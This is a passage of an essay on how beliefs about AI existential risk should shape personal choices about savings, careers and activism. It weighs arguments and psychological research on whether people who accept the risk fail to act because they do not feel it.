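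An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives similar advice, but on the grounds that the risk is probably lower than it feels. The writer takes Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century and divides it by five, to 2%, because detailed predictions about the distant future usually go wrong. For comparison, the writer puts an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1%, of an opioid overdose at 1.5% and of cancer at 14%. People deciding whether to have a child don't normally let the chance of a heroin addiction stop them, and the writer thinks they should treat AI much the same way.

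The division by five is arbitrary, as the writer partly admits. The same division would turn the 90% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe into 18%. The comparison with cancer also somewhat understates the harm from AI, because cancer mostly kills old people while a catastrophe would kill children too. But if 2% per century is right, the practical advice follows, because the risk spread evenly is a discount of 0.02% a year, which no pension saver would notice. A commenter had expected the essay to argue that people should keep their plans even if the risk is high, and pointed out that it argued instead that the risk is low. The essay therefore has little to offer a reader who puts the risk at 50%.

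That reader can use Mowshowitz's advice, which allows a number of departures from normal life:

- *Saving*: continue, to most but not all of the usual extent, since money may also be a way to influence events.
- *Pleasure*: bring forward the things you most want to do, and give fun slightly more priority.
- *Debt*: avoid it, apart from a mortgage, unless you are extremely confident about the timing and can spend the money on something that would change the outcome.
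- *Children*: have them if you want them, unless you are one of very few people with a unique chance to help.

His answer on whether to have children hardly depends on the probability of doom. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and thinks a child's life is worth having even if the world then ends. A parent who cares more about what a child would lose by dying young could disagree with him at the same p(doom). He bases his claim that reckless living soon feels empty on what he has seen and on his expectations about himself, and he allows that people differ. His advice on saving is persuasive if p(doom) is 10% and reasonably persuasive if it is 50%. If it is 90% within 30 years, the arithmetic supports cutting savings much more than he recommends, unless the saver has a good use for the money before the world ends.

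### A fellowship at a third of the pay

Choosing a career can be both a private decision and an attempt to prevent the catastrophe. Matthew Khoriaty, another guest at the picnic, turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year. He took a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of that, because "the world is at risk" and he wants to reduce the danger.

At those rates, he gives up about $133,000 for each year he stays. If he cared only about his own survival and valued his life at the $10 million that US agencies use, he would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1.3 percentage points a year to break even, which hardly anyone can expect to do. If he values every American's life at the same amount, a reduction of about 1 in 25 billion is enough. The choice therefore makes sense mainly as a way to help other people, and it depends on whether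 the fellowship reduces the risk. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, which he thinks makes matters worse.

Khoriaty doesn't give his p(doom), but the more likely he thinks an early catastrophe is, the less he personally loses by forgoing promotions and pension contributions. Similar reasoning applies to Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together and is questioning her plans for a PhD. A doctorate takes years of work before it brings benefits, so a 10% chance of doom should matter little to her if it would happen after 2050 and somewhat more if it would happen in the next five years. She also has to consider whether AI will do much of the work she would be training for.

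### Do people who save really believe it?

If beliefs about doom should affect private plans, other people can use those plans to judge whether the beliefs are sincere. Tyler Cowen does this by asking people who worry about AI whether they are "short the market", meaning whether they have made investments that pay off when share prices fall. Many reply that nobody could collect the winnings after an apocalypse. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen answers that prices should fall beforehand, as evidence of the danger builds. He says that anyone who denies this is predicting that their own arguments will never persuade another investor.

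He repeated the charge in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, where he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with strike prices far below the current market price. A put gives its owner the right to sell at the strike price, so these would pay a great deal in a crash and nothing otherwise. He writes that an investor's short positions "reveal your true soul", and he suspects that worriers don't buy puts because deep down they expect things to turn out tolerably well.

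The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, had already explained why betting against the market makes little sense. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone, so the bet would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. The theory of asset prices supports him. Shares, bonds and cash are all equally useless if everyone is dead, so the chance of sudden extinction affects how much to save but not which of them to hold.

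Cowen's puts are therefore useful only if a crash comes early enough for the owner to spend the winnings. Suppose a put pays 50 times its price in a crash, so it breaks even at a 2% chance of a crash that year. An investor sees a 1% yearly chance of an ordinary crash and a 10% chance of doom within ten years, and thinks a crash would come first in half of the doom cases. Doom then adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash, and at 1.5% the put is still a bad buy. If the investor's probability of doom were 90%, the total would be 5.5% and the put would be a bargain. The challenge thus has some force against people who are very pessimistic and expect plenty of warning, but none against someone who thinks the end would come overnight.

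People who worry about AI often bet that stock prices will rise. Strange Loop Canon lists "we bought Nvidia" as one of their two usual answers to Cowen; the other is that nobody can trade on such an event. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that AI safety people have mostly given him bullish investment advice. He thinks they agree with the optimists that AI will transform the economy, and that an investor who disagreed with both would call it all a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing for the safety camp that its view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

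Chow and colleagues have a more rigorous version of the challenge, based on interest rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be very rich soon. Either belief, if it were widespread, would reduce the supply of savings and push up interest rates. In the standard formula,

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they die), g is expected growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a rising one. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. The essay concludes that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the market is badly wrong, in which case believers should bet on rising rates or borrow while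 loans are cheap.

The essay mentions its most telling result for p(doom) only in passing. Using a well-known set of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive, the model predicts a 30-year rate of 5.8% if the AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. Low rates may therefore be evidence that transformative AI won't arrive soon, but they are almost no evidence about whether it would be deadly.

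In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the essay had conflated two ideas. Someone who knew that the world would end in 2030 shouldn't save for retirement, but they could make money by betting on interest rates only if other investors changed their minds in time. A trader at a large hedge fund added that bond markets don't price in even known events more than a year or two ahead. The authors replied that every bet against a market price relies on others eventually agreeing, so the objection would rule out all such bets. That is fair for most mispricings, but in this case the world may end before anyone can collect.

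Investors seem to care about AI, but recent evidence makes it even harder to tell from bond prices whether they fear it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. But yields could also fall because AI enriches people who save a lot, or because it makes government debt safer.

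Borrowing is a better test of sincerity than betting, because a borrower who expects to die doesn't need anyone else to believe it. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5. Few real loans are that attractive. If someone would be content to borrow at 4% were AI harmless, but the bank charges 8%, the loan makes sense only if the risk of extinction is at least about 4% a year, or a third over ten years. Hubinger's estimate of 10% a decade is about 1% a year, far too low to justify the loan. A commenter on the interest-rate essay pointed out that nobody offers unsecured loans for spending or donations with most of the money due only after 15 years or more.

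Someone with a p(doom) of 10% by 2036 can therefore consistently support the treaty, whose threshold was 5%, while paying into a pension and refusing to borrow. As Mowshowitz puts it, people need vastly less certainty to campaign about AI than to gamble their finances on it. Some people have put money on their views. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly that he has bet against 30-year government bonds.

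The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer for someone who puts the chance of doom by 2036 at 90% and saves exactly as before. They may want the money for a last attempt to change the outcome, or they may not mean the 90%. Mowshowitz thinks many people instead accept the warning but keep it separate from the rest of their thinking, and go on living as if the danger did not exist.

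## What does it mean to internalise a risk, and why might belief not be enough?

To internalise a risk is to come to feel it as real, so that it affects what one wants to do, beyond agreeing that it exists. People who accept the warnings about AI but keep them apart from the rest of their thinking haven't internalised the danger. Jacob Coxon made that complaint about his former colleagues at OpenAI. Behind it is an argument with four premises:

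1. Many people accept that AI poses a serious risk and do nothing about it.
2. Their estimate of the risk is already high enough, and what they lack is feeling.
3. If they felt the danger, they would act.
4. What they did would be the right thing to do.

Before asking what fear would make people do, one has to know whether its absence is what holds them back.

Many people state a high figure and carry on as before. In a mid-2022 survey, 48% of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Only about 17% of the researchers contacted replied, but the field showed little sign that half its members might see such a risk in their own work. One sceptic doubted that the respondents believed their figures. Researchers who distrust abstract arguments may write 10% on a form because somebody asked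 for a number, without treating extinction as something that could happen. If so, they don't really accept the risk, and their inaction needs no further explanation.

### Why the danger doesn't feel real

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* lists reasons why people find the danger hard to believe and act on. One is normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on as usual despite clear signs of disaster. PauseAI says about 80% of people show it in disasters. On 11 September 2001, survivors of the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving, and about 1,000 people stopped to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks.

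Another reason is denial. People dislike thinking about their own deaths, and AI researchers also find it hard to admit that their work may be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in an interview that he hadn't wanted to think about it too much. People instinctively fear heights, sharp teeth and sudden noises, but a superintelligent AI needn't involve any of these. Fear of looking foolish also discourages people from raising the subject.

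Much of this explains why people don't believe in the danger, which is a different problem from believing in it and feeling nothing. The office workers didn't know the towers would fall. A reliable announcement would presumably have emptied the buildings, whatever anyone felt beforehand. PauseAI also describes Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who predicted that the space shuttle Challenger would blow up and fought to stop its 1986 launch. Boisjoly felt the danger intensely, but his managers didn't believe him and he couldn't overrule them. A list of biases also isn't evidence that the danger is real, since someone who calls AI harmless may be in denial or right.

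Scope insensitivity comes closer to describing the missing feeling. Concern tends to grow far more slowly than the number of people affected. In a 1990s study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Even if concern rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in deaths, 8 billion deaths would trouble someone only about five times as much as 100.

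To correct for this, PauseAI says that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths should count as much as the certain deaths of 80 million people. This is an expected-value calculation, so even a group that wants people to feel the danger uses multiplication to work out how much concern it deserves. PauseAI suggests that readers who still don't care think about their friends and family. This may well move them, but it leaves out the scale of the disaster. Someone who imagines losing her children will feel much the same whether everyone else dies or only the people in her street.

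### Two people who changed, and one who wishes he hadn't

The volunteer who founded PauseAI's group in Phoenix, Arizona, says he grew more and more anxious about extinction from March 2023. Over about a year he donated money, helped with projects to bring people into AI safety and volunteered online, but he knew he was avoiding anything that frightened him. Then one evening he broke down sobbing in the shower, feeling for the first time that the world was really going to end and that he wasn't doing enough. He resolved to do whatever he concluded was most useful, even if he didn't want to.

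He decided to start a local group, although he was the only organiser in the state. He began by handing out flyers, which he thought would be hard to get wrong even for someone with social anxiety. Later he met his representatives. After a single meeting, one of them, Stacey Travers, drafted an AI transparency bill and introduced it in the state legislature.

His feelings gave him the resolve to act, but he used reasoning to choose what to do. Someone who had sobbed just as hard and then acted on the feeling alone might have stayed in bed. He was already giving money and time during his year of worry, which complicates the claim that people who believe without feeling do nothing. The breakdown got him to do the things that scared him, and he has kept going without the fear. He says he is no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about things like preparing presentations, and he is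 glad that nobody can fully grasp something so big.

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, fits the argument better. In a conversation with the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov about why so few people respond to the danger, he said he had thought about AI safety for seven years without being scared, and had decided not to work on it. After he saw GPT-4, he imagined in detail how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He now thinks the biggest challenge in AI safety is getting people to internalise the danger. But GPT-4 was also new evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so his estimate of the risk may have risen along with his fear. If it did, it is hard to say which led him to act.

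A third believer had the opposite experience. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is by a student who had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. When he came to feel that he would die, and that AI might kill everyone, he lost much of his motivation to work and cared more about saving himself than about helping others. He also became worse at judging which causes to prioritise. He stresses that he has a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder and had other troubles at the time. Still, his case shows that some people can act on a belief without feeling it, and may act less once they do feel it.

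All three accounts come from people who chose to write or talk about what happened to them. Someone who broke down in the shower and then went back to work as usual would probably not have posted about it.

### When lack of feeling lowers the estimate

The argument assumes that people can have the right estimate and lack only the feeling. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that estimate and feeling are so separate. For years he found the case for AI risk convincing but wasn't afraid. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but could barely picture anything when he thought about AI. A colleague suggested "whirling knives" when he once asked how to imagine AI killing everyone.

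At first he took his calm as a hint that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because feelings lag behind beliefs even when the facts are beyond dispute. Everyone knows that they will die, but many people take it in only when a doctor shows them the scans. Young men may go to war knowing that trenches are horrible, then find that they hadn't really expected the horror.

His calm also affected his estimates. In a report, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that somebody would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. This implies a risk of about 8% (0.05 / 0.65) if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% scared. He concluded that the 5% had been too low.

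He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was a distant prospect when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable. They would put the probability of doom at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% otherwise. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while GPT-6 is still distant, they may guess that even a frighteningly capable model would lead them to estimate only 20%, and so put today's probability at 18%.

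Carlsmith's remedy relies on the rule that today's probability estimate should equal the average of the estimates one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So nobody should think their estimate has more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. Someone at 1% who sees a 20% chance of later reaching 10% is being inconsistent, because those futures alone contribute 2% to the average. People who suspect that the next impressive model will frighten them should therefore raise their estimate now.

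This works only if the later fear is reasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. Holly Elmore suspected that fear had pushed her own estimate too high. Carlsmith's correction is easier to defend than a bare report of fear, because a calm person can also consider whether a 92% chance of safety sounds right for a world with machines that outthink everyone. If it doesn't, the person needed a higher estimate of the risk.

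### Belief and automatic response

In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Szabó Gendler (2007) uses the word "alief" for an automatic reaction that combines how something appears, a feeling and an impulse to act. An alief can conflict with a belief. Her main example is the Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe that the glass will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it. But they also see a drop of thousands of feet and "alieve" that they should get off, and some cling to the side.

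With AI the conflict is reversed. Someone believes there is a danger, but the desk, the coffee and the helpful chatbot all make them feel that everything is fine. If this is the problem, another argument won't help, because the person already agrees, but changing what they see might. Gendler sets her watch five minutes fast, and seeing the later time makes her hurry even though she knows it's wrong.

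Gendler distinguishes alief from doubt. The visitors on the Skywalk aren't worried about a small chance that the glass will break. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% does have doubts, since they think there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe. If they feel calm, their feelings may reflect the more likely outcome. The conflict is much clearer in someone who gives a p(doom) of 90% and feels nothing.

Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, would question whether such a person fully believes what they say. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a man called Ben learns by email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He realises at once that he will need another route, yet on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge. Schwitzgebel argues that people like Ben are somewhere between believing and not believing. On that view, someone who says 10% but lives as if the figure were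 zero hasn't quite accepted the risk. Ben's mistake also has nothing to do with a lack of fear, since a sign at the turning would be enough to correct it.

### A duty to imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought that people in general couldn't feel what their technology could do. He called this the Promethean gap, which *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* describes as a gap between what people produce and what they can imagine, and between what they do and what they can feel. In a 1956 passage quoted by Dawsey, Anders writes that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but can't mourn them sufficiently. In his *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, reproduced by the website Aphelis, he says that the people in charge are "fundamentally incompetent" too, and that it isn't their fault.

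Anders therefore offers a kinder explanation of inaction than callousness. But in a passage that appears in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), he also told people to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserves. If human imagination is as limited as he thought, nobody can do that for 8 billion deaths, though they may be able to feel more than they do now. His instruction also matches fear to the size of the catastrophe and ignores its probability. That made some sense for a weapon that already existed and several governments could use at any time. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, since people disagree about whether anyone will build it.

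His friend Hans Jonas thought people had a duty to fear for those who will live in the distant future. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, explains that their fate doesn't frighten anyone by itself, because nobody knows or loves them, so Jonas concluded that people should seek out this fear "by an effort of reason and imagination". He called the method a heuristics of fear, meaning that fear helps people discover what they care about. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, writes that we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake.

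Nobody can become afraid on command, so a duty to fear seems impossible to obey. Ferguson therefore reads it as a duty to imagine the danger in a way that involves one's feelings, which people can do on purpose. This duty requires reason as well as feeling, because a person must judge that a danger is serious before deciding to spend an evening imagining it.

Ferguson distinguishes whether fear fits its object from whether it is useful. A scuba diver in danger has good reason to be afraid, but panicking is a bad way to reach the surface safely. To fit its object, fear must also be the right strength, which for AI depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Jonas's method can make an estimate matter to someone who already has one, but it can't be used to decide whether that estimate should be 10% or 0.1%.

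### Knowing without believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks the problem lies in belief itself. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he writes that even when people know a catastrophe is coming, "we do not believe what we know". He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. When war came, Bergson was amazed at how easily it had become real. Ivanov describes a similar experience while living in Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the last days he understood that war was possible but felt nothing until it started.

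Dupuy's remedy is to think of the catastrophe as a fact about the future and look back at the present from there. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and when they ask when, he answers "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy will become false.

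The parable illustrates well how imagined grief can lead to action. But Noah has no doubt about the flood, and Dupuy says there is little or no uncertainty about the catastrophes that concern him, such as climate change. There is a great deal of uncertainty about AI. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 10% but thinks as if it were certain will be tempted by measures that make sense only at 90%, such as a permanent worldwide ban. It also matters that the people who come to help Noah, a carpenter and a roofer, know how to build an ark.

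### What feeling can reveal

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser defends emotion on different grounds. In books such as *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that emotions can help people understand the moral side of a risk. A calculation of deaths and benefits may leave out whether the people in danger agreed to the risk, or whether they are the ones who benefit. Indignation and sympathy draw attention to these questions. She also wants people to examine their emotions critically, because emotions can be wrong.

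Suppose a company's leaders believe their product has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and they build it without asking anybody. A bystander who gets angry has noticed that the leaders are imposing this risk on people who never agreed to it, which the 10% doesn't measure. On Roeser's view, an engineer who feels nothing may be missing part of the moral situation as well as a motive to act.

Someone who favours expected value can accept much of this. If imposing a risk without consent is wrong, they can count that wrong against going ahead. People can also recognise unfairness without feeling angry about it. Those who do feel angry may disagree about what is unfair. One may be indignant that a company risks everyone's life, and another that regulators delay a cure for her father's illness. They will have to reason about which grievance is more serious.

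### Feeling that ignores numbers

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that people feeling an intense emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. One of his examples is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock.

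| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical payment to avoid losing $20 | Typical payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid an electric shock. Someone who responds to extinction as these people did to the shock will make nearly the same sacrifices at a p(doom) of 1% as at 99%. Making the danger more vivid could therefore get people to act but also make them less sensitive to its probability, and so worse at choosing between a modest treaty and a permanent ban. Vividness also doesn't show that a danger is real, since a good film can make an alien invasion feel closer than a real danger that nobody has filmed.

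Those who put feeling first can reply that this does no harm if the risk is well above the threshold for acting. That is fair, but someone has to compare the estimated risk with the threshold to know whether it is, and being afraid is no substitute for making that comparison.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a related case in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person brightly and leaves everyone else in the dark. In an experiment he describes, people heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of other children who might need it more.

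Bloom points out that empathy can favour doing nothing about climate change, because the people who would pay more for petrol or lose their jobs are easy to picture, while the future victims are only statistics. AI presents the same problem. It is easy to picture a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure, but nobody can identify the people a treaty would save, because if it works, nothing happens to them. Thinking about one's own family, as PauseAI recommends, would focus empathy on the danger, though a family with a sick child might think of the cure instead.

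Bloom's criticism applies only to sharing other people's feelings, which is different from being afraid. He still wants compassion to motivate people, and he wants them to use reasoning to decide how to help, which is close to what the organiser in Phoenix did.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

People often act on dangers that they don't feel. Most homeowners insure their houses without losing sleep over the risk of fire. But insurance is easy to buy, has a known price and benefits the buyer. Activism against AI risk usually has none of these advantages, which could explain a lot of inaction even if people do feel the danger.

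The simplest explanation is that a researcher who speaks out may lose a salary, colleagues or a reputation. People may also leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. The person with the offer to help a legislator would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 50,000 by accepting it. If they cared only about their own life and valued it at $10 million, helping would be worth $200 to them, far less than a few months of work would cost them. Even if terror made them value their life ten times as much, helping would be worth only $2,000. Like Matthew Khoriaty's fellowship, the work is worth its cost mainly to people who care about others, and being more afraid for themselves would hardly change that.

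Others do nothing because they reasonably doubt that they can help. PauseAI acknowledges that people who take the danger seriously can feel powerless, and ends its essay by telling them to write letters, donate or join a protest. Meindertsma suspects that powerlessness is also one reason people don't internalise the danger, and that they find it easier to take in once they hear of something that might work, such as a pause. Dupuy mentions an English researcher's similar finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think there are solutions. If this is right, people may not feel the danger because they see nothing useful to do about it, and more frightening descriptions of doom won't give them anything to do.

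Disagreement about what would help can also look like a lack of feeling. Ivanov recalls Dario Amodei saying that the chance of human extinction was around 15% but that a pause was too extreme. Ivanov finds this bizarre and takes it as a sign that even people who know the danger don't respond to it properly. But Amodei disagreed with Coxon about what a halt would achieve, and a person can doubt that a pause would help while feeling the danger keenly.

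### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict that different things would get an inactive person to act.

| Why the person does nothing | What should get them to act |
|---|---|
| They don't feel the danger | A vivid account containing no new evidence |
| They don't really believe their figure | Better evidence of the danger |
| Habit | A reminder at the right moment |
| Cost | An easier or better-paid way to help |
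| Free-riding | A pledge that takes effect only if enough people join |
| They doubt that they can help | Evidence that a particular act works |
| Fear of ridicule | Respected colleagues who speak out first |

An experiment could compare several explanations for why people who believe in the risk don't act on it. Researchers would recruit people who already put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% or more but have done nothing about it. They would randomly assign each person to receive a vivid account of how the catastrophe might unfold, good evidence that meetings with legislators change bills, both, or neither. Then they would offer everyone help with arranging such a meeting and count how many people attended, rather than how many said they would, since saying so takes little effort. If the vivid account alone sent many more people to meetings, that would be good evidence that they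 had lacked feeling. If it worked only when combined with the evidence about legislators, fear alone would not have been enough to make them act.

The researchers would also need to ask for everyone's p(doom) again afterwards. Carlsmith's estimate went up when he imagined the danger more concretely, and the same could happen to the participants. If the vivid account raised their estimates from 10% to 30% and they then acted, nobody could tell whether the feeling or the higher estimate had led them to act. The two could also be hard to separate in principle, if people use their feelings to make the estimate.

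Outside an experiment, frightened people who do nothing are useful evidence that inaction doesn't always come from a lack of feeling. Ivanov has clients who work on AI safety and are so anxious that they can't work, which makes them more anxious still. The calm person who lets the legislator's offer lapse is more likely to believe in the risk without having internalised it, because the work is available and likely to help. Even then, a friend should ask whether they would have accepted if the work had taken an afternoon instead of several months.

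## Do fear, anger and hope lead people to act?

Psychologists have run experiments on frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to get people to look after their health. Some participants receive a frightening message and others a milder one or none, and the researchers compare what the groups then think, intend and do. The results are relevant to the third premise of the argument for feeling, that people who felt the danger from AI would act.

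### Fear with something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following a recommendation. The best-known account of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them, and they lose interest if it seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and form an efficacy belief, which is a judgment about whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to do it. People who think they can do something effective try to remove the danger, while the others try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning was exaggerated.

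A smoker who gets a leaflet with a picture of a diseased lung and a clinic's phone number may call the clinic, but one who has already failed to quit six times may throw the leaflet away. On this model, a more vivid description of doom is the wrong thing to give someone who already loses sleep over AI and can think of nothing to do about it.

A meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen (2000), which pooled the results of many studies, found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more and that adding a statement about efficacy helped. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled a much larger set of 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. Fear appeals shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which puts the average person who got the frightening message at about the 61st percentile of those who didn't.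 If 10% of people would have followed the recommendation anyway, a shift that size would raise the share to roughly 16%, assuming behaviour moves as much as the combined measure does.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger effect, as Witte's model predicts. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message had no such statement. Other meta-analyses were less favorable. One by de Hoog and colleagues in 2007 found no effect on some outcomes, and one by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013 found negative effects. Only 9% of the articles in Tannenbaum's larger review were unpublished, so it may include too few studies in which fear appeals had no effect.

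The experiments varied how frightening the message was, but researchers directly measured how frightened people were in only 71 of the 248 studies. In the rest, people may have responded to what they learned about the danger and not to any feeling. Still, some of the messages contain hardly any extra information. One told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, and a more personal version added that every woman might get it and "You also run that risk!", which anyone who understood the statistic already knew. Messages that stressed both the personal risk and its severity had larger effects in the pooled results. This fits the complaint that people can accept a figure without applying it to themselves.

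It is harder to say how much of this carries over to AI. Fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. A frightening speech may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to run a local campaign group. Campaigners also usually can't tell whether a year of work has protected anyone, whereas a vaccine protects the person who gets it.

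### Anger and belonging

Psychologists who study protest have paid more attention to anger than to fear. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results on collective action, which includes demonstrations, petitions and strikes on behalf of a group. A sense of injustice, the belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. Feeling injustice, for example as anger, had a stronger effect than judging something to be unfair. Identifying with a movement had a stronger effect than identifying with a disadvantaged group that had no political cause.

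Van Zomeren and his colleagues used these results to build the social identity model of collective action. In this model, identifying with a group leads people to act, partly by making them angrier on its behalf and more confident that it can win. A larger meta-analysis by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren in 2021 added moral conviction, the sense that a principle is at stake, and found that it was also correlated with collective action.

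This supports the advocates of feeling, but most of them recommend a different feeling. Jacob Coxon asked researchers to imagine the next few years, and PauseAI asks readers to think of their families. Both exercises are more likely to produce dread than anger, which needs somebody to blame. A campaigner could give people somebody to blame by pointing out that a few companies are risking everyone's lives and never asked permission. If belonging matters as much as the model suggests, the picnic in San Francisco where people worried about AI could meet may have done more for the campaign than its organiser's call for skilful fear.

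Many of these results are correlations, so taking part in activism could also cause the feelings. People who join a march because a friend invited them, for example, may come home angrier and more attached to the movement.

Research on climate change shows why the difference between correlation and experiment matters. In a Norwegian survey published in 2023, Thea Gregersen and colleagues found that anger was more closely linked to activism than the other climate emotions they measured. A year later, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published an experiment in which 59,440 people in 63 countries each received one of 11 short interventions or none. A gloomy account of what climate change will do increased information sharing on social media more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and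 several got them to do less.

Judged only by the number of posts people shared, the gloomy message would look like a success. But sharing a post takes a few seconds, and the experiment shows that a feeling strong enough to prompt it may not be enough to make people do more demanding work. The interventions lasted only minutes, so the experiment can't rule out that living with a fear for months would have a different effect.

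### Nuclear war in the 1980s

The closest parallel to the dispute about AI comes from the last decade of the Cold War, when many Americans thought there was a real chance of nuclear war and expected to die in one, but carried on as usual. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, yet most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, but hardly anyone wrote to a representative, joined an organisation or even signed a petition. The largest disarmament march of the period brought about 750,000 people to New York in June 1982. Darland (1985), in *Attitudes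 Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, calculates that this was a third of one percent of the US population.

Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely thought about her illness, lived normally, and believed that nothing she did would change her odds. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Many psychologists at the time also thought the public was in denial, and wrote about "psychic numbing" and suppressed fear. Fiske was unconvinced. She warned that researchers who feel strongly about an issue tend to assume that everyone else does too, and then have to explain why people don't show it. She argued that if ordinary people were right that their activism would have no effect, their inaction wasn't irrational, because the size of an event is different from one's chance of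 preventing it.

That is the expected-value view, from a social psychologist who wanted more people to be active. It also weakens the second premise of the argument for feeling, because someone who does nothing may already feel as strongly as their chances of helping would justify.

#### Activists and survivalists

In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw studied antinuclear activists, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and planned evacuations. The table is based on Fiske's account of what was known about both groups.

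| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|
| Is nuclear war likely? | More likely than most people think, in some studies | Relatively likely, in some studies |
| Can people prevent it? | Yes | No |
| Can people survive it? | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible? | Governments create the risk, and citizens can and should prevent it | Historical forces |
| Do they worry? | More than average, in some studies | Little |

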